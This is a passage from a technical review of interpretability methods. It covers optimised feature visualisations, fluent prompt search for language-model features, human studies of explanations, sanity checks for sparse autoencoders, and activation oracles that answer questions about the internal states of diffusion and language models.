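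Comparing pairs of pictures reduces the problem, because anything MiniSD adds to both pictures cancels out. Neukirch and colleagues show what a concept contributes by cutting its part of the activations to 25% and generating pictures before and after the cut from the same random start. For the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the differences for three concepts fell on the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. Some of MiniSD's additions may remain in the comparison, because it may add new content in place of the weakened concept.

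In latent visualisation by optimisation, the generator that supplies the starting picture is also the model under study. This makes individual features harder to interpret, though it is less of a problem for someone studying the model's prior as a whole. Suppose the pictures for the human-figure feature all showed men. The feature might respond more strongly to men, or the model might draw people as men by default. Measuring the feature's activation on matched pictures of men and women would distinguish these explanations without any optimisation.

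### Finding text that activates a feature

Optimisation is harder for language models because text consists of separate tokens. A program can make a pixel slightly greener, but it can't move "dog" slightly towards "wolf". It could adjust the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, but the result usually lies between real tokens, and replacing it with the nearest real token can lose most of the feature's activation.

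Most current methods build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to find prompts that bypass a model's safety training. The program computes how the activation would change if a little of each alternative token were mixed into a position. No real prompt can contain such a mixture, but the result roughly indicates which full token swaps are worth trying. The program tries some of them and keeps the best.

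On its own, GCG tends to produce gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore look for a prompt t that maximises

f(t) − λ · H(t)

where f(t) is the activation and H(t) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens, with p the probability that a language model gives each one after the text before it. Fluent text has a low cross-entropy. Since the best λ varies from feature to feature, the program keeps eight prompts, each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it makes 32 variants of each prompt and selects the best for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the set, which helps it to escape dead ends. A run of 300 rounds takes about 200 seconds.

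The second term adds the language model's prior to the objective, so priors mix here as well. Thompson and colleagues took the neuron from Pythia-12B and used the same model to measure fluency.

Their best example is a neuron that responds to phrases that introduce examples. The optimised prompts contained "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", but also the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie example, if". Finding these in ordinary text would require a very large dataset. The optimised prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the highest-activating text of similar fluency from 500 million tokens of training text.

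But the method was unreliable. In 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random start. The neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts at activations below 5, so the strongest prompts make it look more selective than it is. For random directions in the model's activations, searching 100 million tokens of text found slightly better fluent examples than the optimisation did.

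*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for fluent changes to a text that activate chosen features, includes two extensions that use other language models to keep the prompts readable. One asks a large language model for variations on the current prompts. The other keeps the tokens with the highest activations and has a second model rewrite the text around them. In prompts made the second way, the kept tokens are better evidence of what the feature responds to, because the rest may mainly reflect the second model's prior.

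Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (*ADAPT*, 2026) question whether fluency is necessary. They tested several methods on 486 SAE features from six layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Their own method builds prompts from tokens that the model considers likely, then improves them by swapping tokens. It keeps several groups of prompts separate so that they don't all become variants of one prompt. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, and a higher activation than Thompson and colleagues' method on 78.6%.

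They also found that GCG so often gets stuck because swaps the gradient ranked highly were only slightly more likely to help than those it ranked lower. However, the few very large improvements did come mostly from the top of the ranking. Repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation in the dataset.

Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations but barely changed how interpretable three raters found the prompts, which they scored from 1 to 5 for 60 features. Prompts with higher activations tended to score better, even when they were gibberish. With images, by contrast, nothing works without some constraint on plausibility. The likely reason is that a token already carries meaning, so a jumble of tokens may still contain a recognisable word, while a jumble of pixels rarely contains a recognisable object.

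The raters saw an explanation of each feature and its dataset examples next to the prompts, so a high score means they could recognise a pattern they already knew about. It doesn't show that they could have worked out the pattern from the prompts alone. One rater was also an author of the study.

An optimisation run takes about 80 seconds, and one of the dictionaries in this study has about 16,000 directions, so visualising all of them would take roughly 15 days on one graphics card. A dataset search covers every direction in a single pass, so optimisation makes more sense for a few important features or for combinations that are rare in ordinary text. For example, when Cardoso and colleagues maximised a feature for Marvel films together with one for magnets, the resulting prompt contained the phrase "Stark magnet".

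## Testing whether the picture is right

The optimised pictures of diagonal strokes activated their feature more than twice as strongly as ordinary inputs do. They show how the network responds to an extreme input, but someone reading the model's prior wants to know what the feature does while the model makes ordinary pictures. Nearly all the evidence on whether responses to extreme inputs are a good guide to a feature's ordinary behaviour comes from image classifiers, so it applies to generators only by analogy.

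### Comparing optimised pictures with photographs, layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this in Inception-V1, the classifier also called GoogLeNet. They visualised units in the last layer because each responds to one known class. If a picture optimised for the "cat" unit contains what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

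For every layer, they measured the similarity between the activations for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and an optimised picture for the same class

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's activations from lowest to highest for each picture and correlates the two rankings. They then rescaled the result for the optimised pictures:

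normalised similarity = (S_optimised − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

Suppose two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.50, a cat and an aeroplane 0.30, and a cat photograph and an optimised cat 0.32. The score is then (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. A score of 1 would mean the network processes the optimised cat just like another cat photograph.

Comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers sampled ten classes, with ten optimised pictures for each. The similarity score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimised picture of a cat resembled a cat photograph about as much as a photograph of a flower or a pizza did. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

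Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because optimised pictures are unlike anything in the training data. They recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs, one of which (NINCO) contains only classes that the network never learned. Even there, two photographs of the same class were much more alike than a photograph and an optimised picture, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the gap, although optimised pictures may be further from the training data than NINCO is.

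Layout could explain part of it. The comparison seems to be made position by position, since the largest layer has 802,816 values, or 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. Optimised pictures often repeat an object many times, so the right channels could be active in the wrong places. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, but they rarely repeat an object like this. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much layout contributes.

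A picture can also pass the check and still be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training pictures always show cows on grass. A realistic optimised picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the cow has no effect on the unit. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised pictures mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

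### The limits of knowing a maximum

The same paper proves that an optimised picture can guarantee little. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for picture x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes the best case, in which the visualisation returns the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. Someone then predicts f(x) for other pictures using any rule they like.

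One such rule is always to guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a largest error below half the range, because for any unit and any rule, there is another possible unit with the same visualisation for which the rule's largest error is at least that large.

Two units that each take a single input x between 0 and 1 show why. The first unit's activation stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 at x = 1. The second's rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. A visualisation could return x = 0 as the lowest point and x = 1 as the highest for both. But at x = 0.5 the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1, so any single guess at the activation there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

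Knowing more about the unit helps only if the unit is very simple:

| What someone knows about the unit | Can they reliably predict its activation, even roughly? | Can they reliably tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, or always rises or always falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
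| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

This result describes the worst case. The misleading units in the proof are simple enough for a network to compute, but nobody knows how often training produces anything like them. The theorem also counts errors on every possible input, most of which look like noise, so predicting activations only for realistic pictures may be much easier.

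If the theory is relevant to real networks, units that behave more like linear functions should be easier to interpret. The evidence for this is weak. Across 84 units, those whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimisation were somewhat easier for people to interpret (correlation 0.36). A second measure of linearity, based on the whole optimisation, had no relation to interpretability.

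### Experiments with people

People may still learn something useful from optimised pictures without any guarantee. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception-V1. Participants saw reference pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

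In the first experiment, 10 participants were right 82% of the time with optimised reference pictures and 92% of the time with real photographs. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, there was no significant difference between people familiar with such networks and people who weren't. When participants saw only one strongly activating picture, accuracy was 65% if it was optimised and 73% if it was a photograph.

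This task somewhat favours photographs, because people match photographs with photographs. It also doesn't test the main argument for optimisation, which is that optimisation separates what a unit responds to from what merely occurs alongside it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second task to test this. Participants saw a strongly activating photograph and two copies of it, each with a square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If optimised pictures isolate the cause of the activation, they should help people see which part matters.

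The experiment used 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Optimised pictures helped the crowdworkers a little, but no more than photographs did. Crowdworkers were right about 67% of the time with optimised pictures, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Those who saw no reference pictures scored 60%, and always choosing the copy in which the main object was least hidden would have scored 63%. The two researchers, who knew the task well, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

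Both experiments used one network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task on nine networks with up to 89 million parameters and up to 400 million training pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine networks, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Optimised pictures were less helpful than photographs for every network.

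People normally had to choose between the photographs with the most extreme activations in the whole dataset. The most worrying result came when the researchers made the task harder by taking photographs from around the 99th percentile instead. Accuracy with optimised pictures as explanations then fell almost to chance on the two networks they tested, and accuracy with photographs as explanations also dropped sharply. A feature that contributes to a default is presumably active at moderate levels in many pictures, and these explanations did worst on such pictures.

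### Newer studies

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in the two-photograph task. The researchers replaced the strongly activating reference pictures with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. People could apparently rule out one answer from the weakly activating pictures. The 2023 study had put ResNet-50 ahead of the transformer, at 83% to 80%, but the transformer is ahead when accuracy is measured from these new baselines.

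This shortcut could also have helped participants when they saw photographs in the study by Borowski and colleagues. It can't explain the result with a single reference picture, though, because participants saw no weakly activating pictures in that version and still did better with a photograph.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. Participants saw an optimised picture, nine photographs and heatmaps for an SAE direction. They then either described the direction in words or clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median clicking score was 86 for a classifier trained on labelled pictures and between 71 and 80 for the four general-purpose networks of similar size.

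Participants felt most confident about the directions from DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score. This is a reason to be cautious about audits like the one by Bohacek and colleagues, which depends on people naming DINOv2 directions from the pictures that activate them. The study doesn't show what the optimised picture contributed, because participants also saw the photographs and heatmaps.

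Better optimisation may help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO, a newer method, that used the covered photographs and had 174 participants. The type of visualisation significantly affected accuracy. Görgün and colleagues based a multiple-choice test on earlier studies, and their own method, VITAL, did best. But a new method should beat both photographs and older optimised pictures, since photographs are much easier to find.

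No comparable study with people seems to exist for pictures optimised from a generator's features. The closest evidence uses an automated judge and no optimised pictures. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a description of each direction from the pictures that activated it most, with the active areas marked in blue, and then judged whether single pictures fitted that description. SAE directions generally scored higher than neurons.

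A second kind of dictionary, built from actual activations, scored about as well as the SAEs, but the researchers could see a difference that the scores didn't reflect. The second dictionary's directions mostly tracked colours, textures and regions, while the SAE directions tracked more concrete things such as hats and faces. Shabalin and colleagues warn that their judge may reward simple properties such as colour.

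### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network can also contain directions that are easy to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance.

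A language model wrote a description of each SAE direction. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens fit the description. In many settings, especially in the larger models, directions from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

The likely reason is that a random network still receives structured input. The word "dog" enters as the same vector each time, and random layers can preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find a "dog" direction. In a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, scores were close to chance.

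These results undermine the use of a high average score as evidence that training produced a feature. They don't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, because the average score doesn't capture how many different tokens activate each direction. Heap and colleagues measured this separately. In random networks, most directions stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range in later layers.

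Something similar could happen with images. A convolutional network with random weights can pass on information about colour, so an SAE might find a "green" direction in a generator that was never trained on letters. Finding such a direction in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to make letters green. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' layout probes did far better on the trained network than on a random one.

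In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and introduced randomness into the SAE. They fixed some of its directions or activation patterns at random values, or let each direction move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted SAEs nearly matched normal ones on how well descriptions predicted activations (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on identifying a concept from a single direction (0.69 compared with 0.72).

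They also matched normal SAEs at editing facts, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. The test is to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. A successful intervention therefore doesn't by itself show that an SAE has found the right directions.

The closest matches in reconstruction and editing came from SAEs whose directions were only partly random. Each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting direction fell to 0.8, so up to 36% of its squared length could be learned (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). With completely fixed directions, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. Training seems to matter, but less than the standard scores suggest.

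In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE could therefore reconstruct a generator's activations well and still miss the rarer parts of its prior.

### How defenders reply

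Olah and colleagues, who support feature visualisation, wrote in 2017 that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and recommended combining it with other tools. In the covered-photograph experiment, which tested only one simple combination, five photographs and four optimised pictures did no better than nine photographs. Looking at both kinds of image should help most when they disagree, as with the captioning network that associated branches with birds, but an average over randomly chosen units may include few such cases.

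Another reply is to show several varied pictures. That experiment already used sets of nine optimised pictures, made with an objective that rewards variety. The theorem also applies to varied pictures, because two units can share five or ten high points and behave differently between those points. Varied pictures can still correct particular mistakes, such as thinking a unit responds to dogs' heads when it responds to fur.

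The best-supported reply is to treat an optimised picture as a hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues agree, and recommend the pictures for exploration but not confirmation. On average, photographs seem to yield good hypotheses with less effort. Optimisation is most useful when the photographs have no obvious theme, as with the diagonal strokes, or when the things in them always occur together.

### A procedure for reviewers

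Suppose a researcher says a direction in a diffusion model responds to green and helps make the letter A green. A reviewer could ask the researcher to write down this description and then run five tests of it.

1. **Use several seeds.** Optimise at least five pictures from different random starts, and repeat some of the runs from a starting picture made for an unrelated feature. The description fails if it fits only one or two of the pictures, or if the green appears only when the starting picture was already green. Pictures with two or three clear themes may mean that the direction is polysemantic.

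2. **Compare with an untrained network.** Randomise the denoising network's weights, keeping the mean and variance of each matrix, and train a new SAE on its activations. Run the same optimisation from the same starting pictures. Then mix the results with the real ones and have people describe them without knowing which are which. If they find equally clear themes in both, the clarity isn't evidence of anything the model learned. Random directions in the trained network are a useful second control.

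3. **Compare the activation with its normal range.** Record the direction's activation in a few thousand ordinary runs, at the same denoising step. An optimised picture that doesn't reach the normal range has failed to show what activates the direction. One far above it is suspect, though overshooting alone doesn't settle the matter, as the diagonal strokes showed. The reviewer can stop the optimisation earlier, while the activation is still normal, and check whether the green is already there. The layer-by-layer comparison belongs here too. It fails if the optimised picture is no more similar to ordinary pictures with a high activation than unrelated pictures are.

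4. **Predict activations on held-out pictures.** Show one group of people the optimised pictures, a second group dataset examples and a third group nothing. Ask all three which of two new pictures activates the direction more, and include moderate activations. The optimised pictures fail if they help no more than seeing nothing, or if accuracy drops to chance away from the extremes. Small tests can't detect this. To have an 80% chance of telling 67% from 60%, each group needs to give about 740 independent answers.

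5. **Switch the feature off and up.** Generate several hundred letters from the plain prompt, then repeat the runs with the direction set to zero and again with it strengthened. Count the green letters each time. The claim about the default fails if the count barely changes, if a random direction of the same size changes it as much, or if the letters turn green only when the picture is also falling apart.

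Pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one attribute are especially useful for the fourth test, because they show whether the direction responds to the colour or to something that comes with it. For the letter A, a reviewer could compare the letter in green and in red, and then a green leaf and a red one. Klotz and colleagues (2026) built two sets of single-attribute pairs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and used them to test SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2. Very large dictionaries sometimes did worse than moderately sized ones.

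The fifth test can fail for reasons unrelated to the description. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that a direction for anime style changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person". Steering at every step also caused visible artefacts, so they steered only the first five of seven steps. A reviewer should try several prompts, steps and strengths before concluding that a direction has no effect. If a direction predicts green on held-out pictures but never changes the colour of the letter, it may still be a good detector of green, but the researcher has to look elsewhere for the cause of the default.

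## Putting activations into words

A person has to interpret each optimised picture, and a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Both methods become impractical for a network with thousands of features. Some researchers therefore have a language model name each feature from the pictures that activate it. Others train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. With such a model, someone could stop a run partway and ask what colour the letter A will be.

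### Naming features automatically

To name a feature, a program shows a vision-language model some pictures that activate the feature and some that don't, and asks what the first group has in common. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested how best to do this by naming SAE features from networks that analyse pictures, using synthetic faces, microscope slides of tissue and satellite images.

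They scored each name by whether it predicts the feature. A judge model receives the name and up to 200 new pictures, half of which activate the feature, and decides which pictures fit the name. More example pictures helped on all three datasets, but the other choices had no single best answer:

| Choice | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the examples | Two grids | Separate pictures | Separate pictures |
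| Lowest activation to include, among pictures that activate the feature | 80th percentile | 40th percentile | 50th percentile |
| Pictures for contrast | Generated copies that differ in the feature | Random pictures | Random pictures |

In real data, the inputs that activate a feature most strongly are often atypical. A feature for pale staining, for example, may respond most to an empty slide. Generated copies worked for faces because a program can remove glasses without changing the rest of the image. It is much less clear what should replace the water in a satellite image of open water.

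The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of pictures fitting the name that activate the feature) with recall (the share of activating pictures that fit the name). It needs careful reading because an uninformative name can beat random guessing, which gives 50%. The name "a picture" fits everything, so it has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. The best F1 for faces was also 67%, so F1 alone doesn't show that the names carry information, but their precision of 73% does.

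Meissen and colleagues also automatically named directions from probes trained on known facial attributes. The automatic names scored 85% to 88%, and the true names scored 88%. The naming step evidently works well when a direction has a clear meaning, so some of the low scores for SAE features may be due to the features rather than the naming.

### Language models that answer questions about activations

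A feature's name describes it across many pictures. To learn from such names what a model represents at one moment, you would have to look up every active feature and work out what they mean together. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) instead trained a language model, the decoder, to answer open questions about another language model's activations.

To build the training data, they gave the target model an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an ordinary question, and recorded its activations. A third model wrote questions and answers about the target model's behaviour, and they trained the decoder to give those answers. For some examples they withheld the activations at the instruction, because the decoder could otherwise have learned to copy out the word "pirate" without interpreting anything.

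Earlier methods fed activations into a copy of the model that hadn't been trained to read them. This often failed because activations from a middle layer differ from the model's normal input. Training the copy as a decoder fixes this, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists how well the learned translation generalises as an open problem. In one test, the target model played a famous person and the decoder had to help identify who it was. The decoder outperformed GPT-4, which read the conversation, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

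In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders, which they called activation oracles, on about a million examples of more varied tasks, including predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low.

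### An oracle for diffusion models

Yamamoto and colleagues adapted the idea to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their oracle works like this:

1. Record the activations after block 8, 14 or 20 at one denoising step. There are 1,024 positions in the image, with 1,536 numbers at each.
2. Treat the positions as a 32 × 32 grid and shrink it to 8 × 8 with a small convolutional network. This leaves 64 vectors of the size that the language model uses for its tokens.
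3. Rescale each vector to the length of an ordinary token vector. If that length is 2, a vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6).
4. Put the 64 vectors in front of a question and give both to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

The researchers trained the small network together with an add-on to the language model's weights. They used 500,000 generated pictures and about 2.5 million question-answer pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the pairs from the prompts and finished pictures. The researchers trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Each took about nine days to train on one graphics card. An oracle is less accurate at steps far from the one it was trained for.

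Some questions ask about things in the prompt, and others about details the prompt doesn't mention, like the colour of the letter A. To make guessing harder, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna try to answer each picture-specific question without seeing the prompt or picture, and discarded those it answered correctly with enough confidence.

They compared the oracle with a vision-language model of 11 billion parameters that saw the preview ẑ₀, decoded to pixels. They also ran the oracle without activations, and with activations shuffled between questions. These are the results at step 6, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge:

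| What the answering model received | Correct on details in the prompt | Correct on unmentioned details |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| The half-finished picture (vision-language model) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| The right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The right activations therefore add about 29 percentage points on unmentioned details. The oracle's lead over the vision-language model is harder to interpret, because the oracle was trained on millions of examples about this generator and the vision-language model had no special training on blurry previews. Training the vision-language model on previews would show how much of the lead comes from information that the preview lacks.

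### What becomes readable when

Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions about unmentioned details into 12 categories. Accuracy on layout, the presence of objects, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, which suggests that the model determines these early. Accuracy on texture, the exact kind of object, clothing and hair, and colour improved much more. Most of the gain for colour and material came between steps 6 and 13, while most of the gain for the number of objects came between steps 13 and 21.

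According to the paper, low accuracy at step 6 could mean that the information isn't there yet or that the oracle can't extract it. Flat accuracy is ambiguous too. A question such as "Are any people visible?" has only two likely answers, so an oracle could do fairly well on it at every step by guessing. A separate shuffled control for each category would help detect such guessing.

The latent is still mostly noise when colour becomes much easier to read at step 13, where the noise level σ_t is 0.765, compared with 0.913 at step 6. The late arrival of colour therefore does not necessarily conflict with the prompt-switching experiments, in which a colour usually had to be in the prompt early.

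In October 2026 Dahary and colleagues reported that the vectors at the prompt's positions, not just those at the image positions, contain a lot of information about the finished picture early in the run. Yamamoto and colleagues, who summarise that study, note that it covered only pictures of a single person.

### Does the oracle read the picture or guess it?

The questions about unmentioned details matter most for a study of priors, because the generator had to supply those details itself. The oracle's own priors can also distort the results most on these questions. Without any activations, it answered 36% of them correctly, three times its rate on questions about the prompt. Part of the difference arises because the filter was stricter for prompt questions, but many details of a picture are also easy to guess.

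The shuffled control shows that the oracle doesn't rely on such guesses alone. But the activations contain information about the prompt, so the oracle could still infer that the picture shows a doctor in a hospital and guess a white coat. To check this, Yamamoto and colleagues gave the full prompt to the untrained version of the same language model, and gave the vision-language model both the prompt and the preview. The oracle beat both on unmentioned details at every step.

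That comparison still favours the oracle, because only the oracle was trained on half a million pictures showing how Stable Diffusion 3.5 tends to fill in what prompts omit. It may detect that the prompt is for a letter and answer "dark green" because this model usually makes letters dark green, whatever the current run is doing. The right baseline would be a language model trained on the same questions, with the prompt's text in place of the activations. That model would also be interesting in itself, as a searchable summary of the generator's defaults.

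There is some evidence that the oracle isn't just guessing from the prompt. Its accuracy on details in the prompt stayed about the same from step to step, while its accuracy on unmentioned details rose. Better recognition of the prompt can't easily explain that rise, so the oracle must be picking up more about the particular picture as the run goes on. Whether it is just guessing is most in doubt at step 6, where the results are also the most striking.

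A stricter shuffle would settle much of this. There was only one picture per prompt, so almost all the shuffled activations came from other prompts. One could instead generate "capital letter a" from several hundred random starts and shuffle the activations among those runs. If the oracle's accuracy on colour then drops, its answers depend on the colour of the individual letter. If accuracy stays the same, they reflect the default colour.

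Counting finished letters is still the easier way to find the most common colour. The oracle is more useful for finding when the colour becomes readable and which parts of the network produce it.

### Steering through the oracle

If the oracle's answers rested on accidental patterns in the activations, pushing the generator towards a different answer shouldn't change the picture in the intended way. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to the generator's weights for each of eight attributes, such as pencil sketch, golden-hour light and rain. They chose questions with a desired and an undesired answer, for example "Pencil" and "Photography" for the medium. With ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ as the average log-probability per token that the oracle gives to the two answers, the training minimises

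log(1 + e^(ℓ⁻ − ℓ⁺))

This is 0.69 when the answers are equally likely and 0.05 when the desired one leads by 3. A second term keeps the oracle's answers about the subject and framing close to what they were.

Any method can succeed by replacing the whole picture, so the study compared methods under a limit on how much the pictures change, as measured by DreamSim, a model of how different two pictures look to people. One rival used the vision-language model and the preview in place of the oracle. The other, Concept Sliders, trains an add-on from a pair of phrases such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". The table gives the share of pictures in which GPT-5.6 Luna saw the attribute:

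| Largest average change allowed | Oracle | Concept Sliders | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.406 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 0.4 | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.273 |
| 0.5 | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.312 |

The oracle clearly does better than the vision-language model, so its answers are tied to something that affects the picture. Its lead over Concept Sliders at the tightest limit may be partly due to the choice of strengths tested. The researchers tried six strengths for the oracle but only four for the sliders, each double the last. For watercolour, the sliders scored 0.19 at the first limit and 1.00 at the second, so an intermediate strength might have done much better at the 0.3 limit. The researchers also chose the strengths using the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used for the scores.

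### Finding the components behind an attribute

The oracle can also help to locate an attribute in the network. Take two prompts that differ only in "red door" and "blue door", and start both runs from the same noise. Let M be the log-probability that the oracle gives to "red" minus the one it gives to "blue". For each component, such as an attention head, the method multiplies two things:

score = (output in the red run − output in the blue run) · (average gradient of M with respect to that output)

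If a component's output differs by 2 between the runs and M rises by an average of 0.3 for each unit, the score is 0.6. The average covers the gradients at 32 points between the two runs, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading.

Yamamoto and colleagues scored 1,375 components in this way. They then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring components in one run with those from the other, at every step, and checked whether the attribute switched. Replacing only four components switched it in 56.2% of cases, compared with 32.5% for components chosen with the vision-language model and 7.5% for random ones. With 32 components, the figures were 86.3%, 60.0% and 12.5%.

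These averages cover five attributes with 16 pairs each, and two of the attributes account for most of the oracle's advantage. With four components, the oracle scored 0.500 against the preview's 0.062 on rendering style, such as oil painting or watercolour, and 0.625 against 0.125 on whether the subject is wet. On the colour of a door it was barely ahead (0.500 to 0.438), and with 16 components the two methods tied. Someone tracing the green of the letter A might do nearly as well with the preview.

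A successful swap also doesn't show that a component specialises in the attribute. The MLP in the first block scored highly for every attribute, and since the two runs differ in little else, copying any important component across will tend to carry the attribute with it. In a further experiment, the researchers attached the steering add-on to only eight components. The attribute appeared in 34% of pictures when these were its own top eight, 17% when they were the top eight for a different attribute and 8% when they were chosen at random. This suggests that some components are specific to an attribute, though much of the effect is shared across attributes.

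Both prompts in each pair specify the attribute, so these scores describe how the generator carries out a request. Its default when the prompt leaves the attribute out might depend on other components. To study that default, a researcher could compare two runs of the plain prompt that happened to produce different colours.

The study covers one generator, and the researchers trained each oracle only once, so the results might change with another model or another random start. They also relied on AI judges without checking their judgments against people's. In the reading test, the judges, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed on more than 90% of the oracle's answers. But they didn't see the picture and compared each answer with a reference answer written by GPT-5.6 Luna, so their agreement can't reveal mistakes in the references.

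### Invented answers

About a third of the diffusion oracle's answers about unmentioned details were wrong at step 6, and an answer written as a plain sentence doesn't show whether it is a guess. Researchers have studied this problem much more closely in language models.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tests the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released. In one test, 49.4% of the answers were too vague or generic to be much use. When the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from the target model's activations, it offered "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369. Another test used the same neutral phrase from a run where the model had all the information it needed and from one where some was missing. The oracle classified both the same way in 53 of 54 cases.

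On topics that Chinese models avoid, the oracle occasionally revealed more without the activations than with them, because it had learned the same facts in its own training. The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends testing without activations as a standard check, and Yamamoto and colleagues included such a test.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five measures of an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. The confidence that the oracle stated gave no useful signal. In one example, it reported 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. A better measure was how often the most common answer came back when they asked the same question twenty times. The best method, which requires knowing the possible answers in advance, was to compute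 the oracle's probability for each.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) filtered its oracle's answers by how many samples agreed. Without the filter, the oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time.

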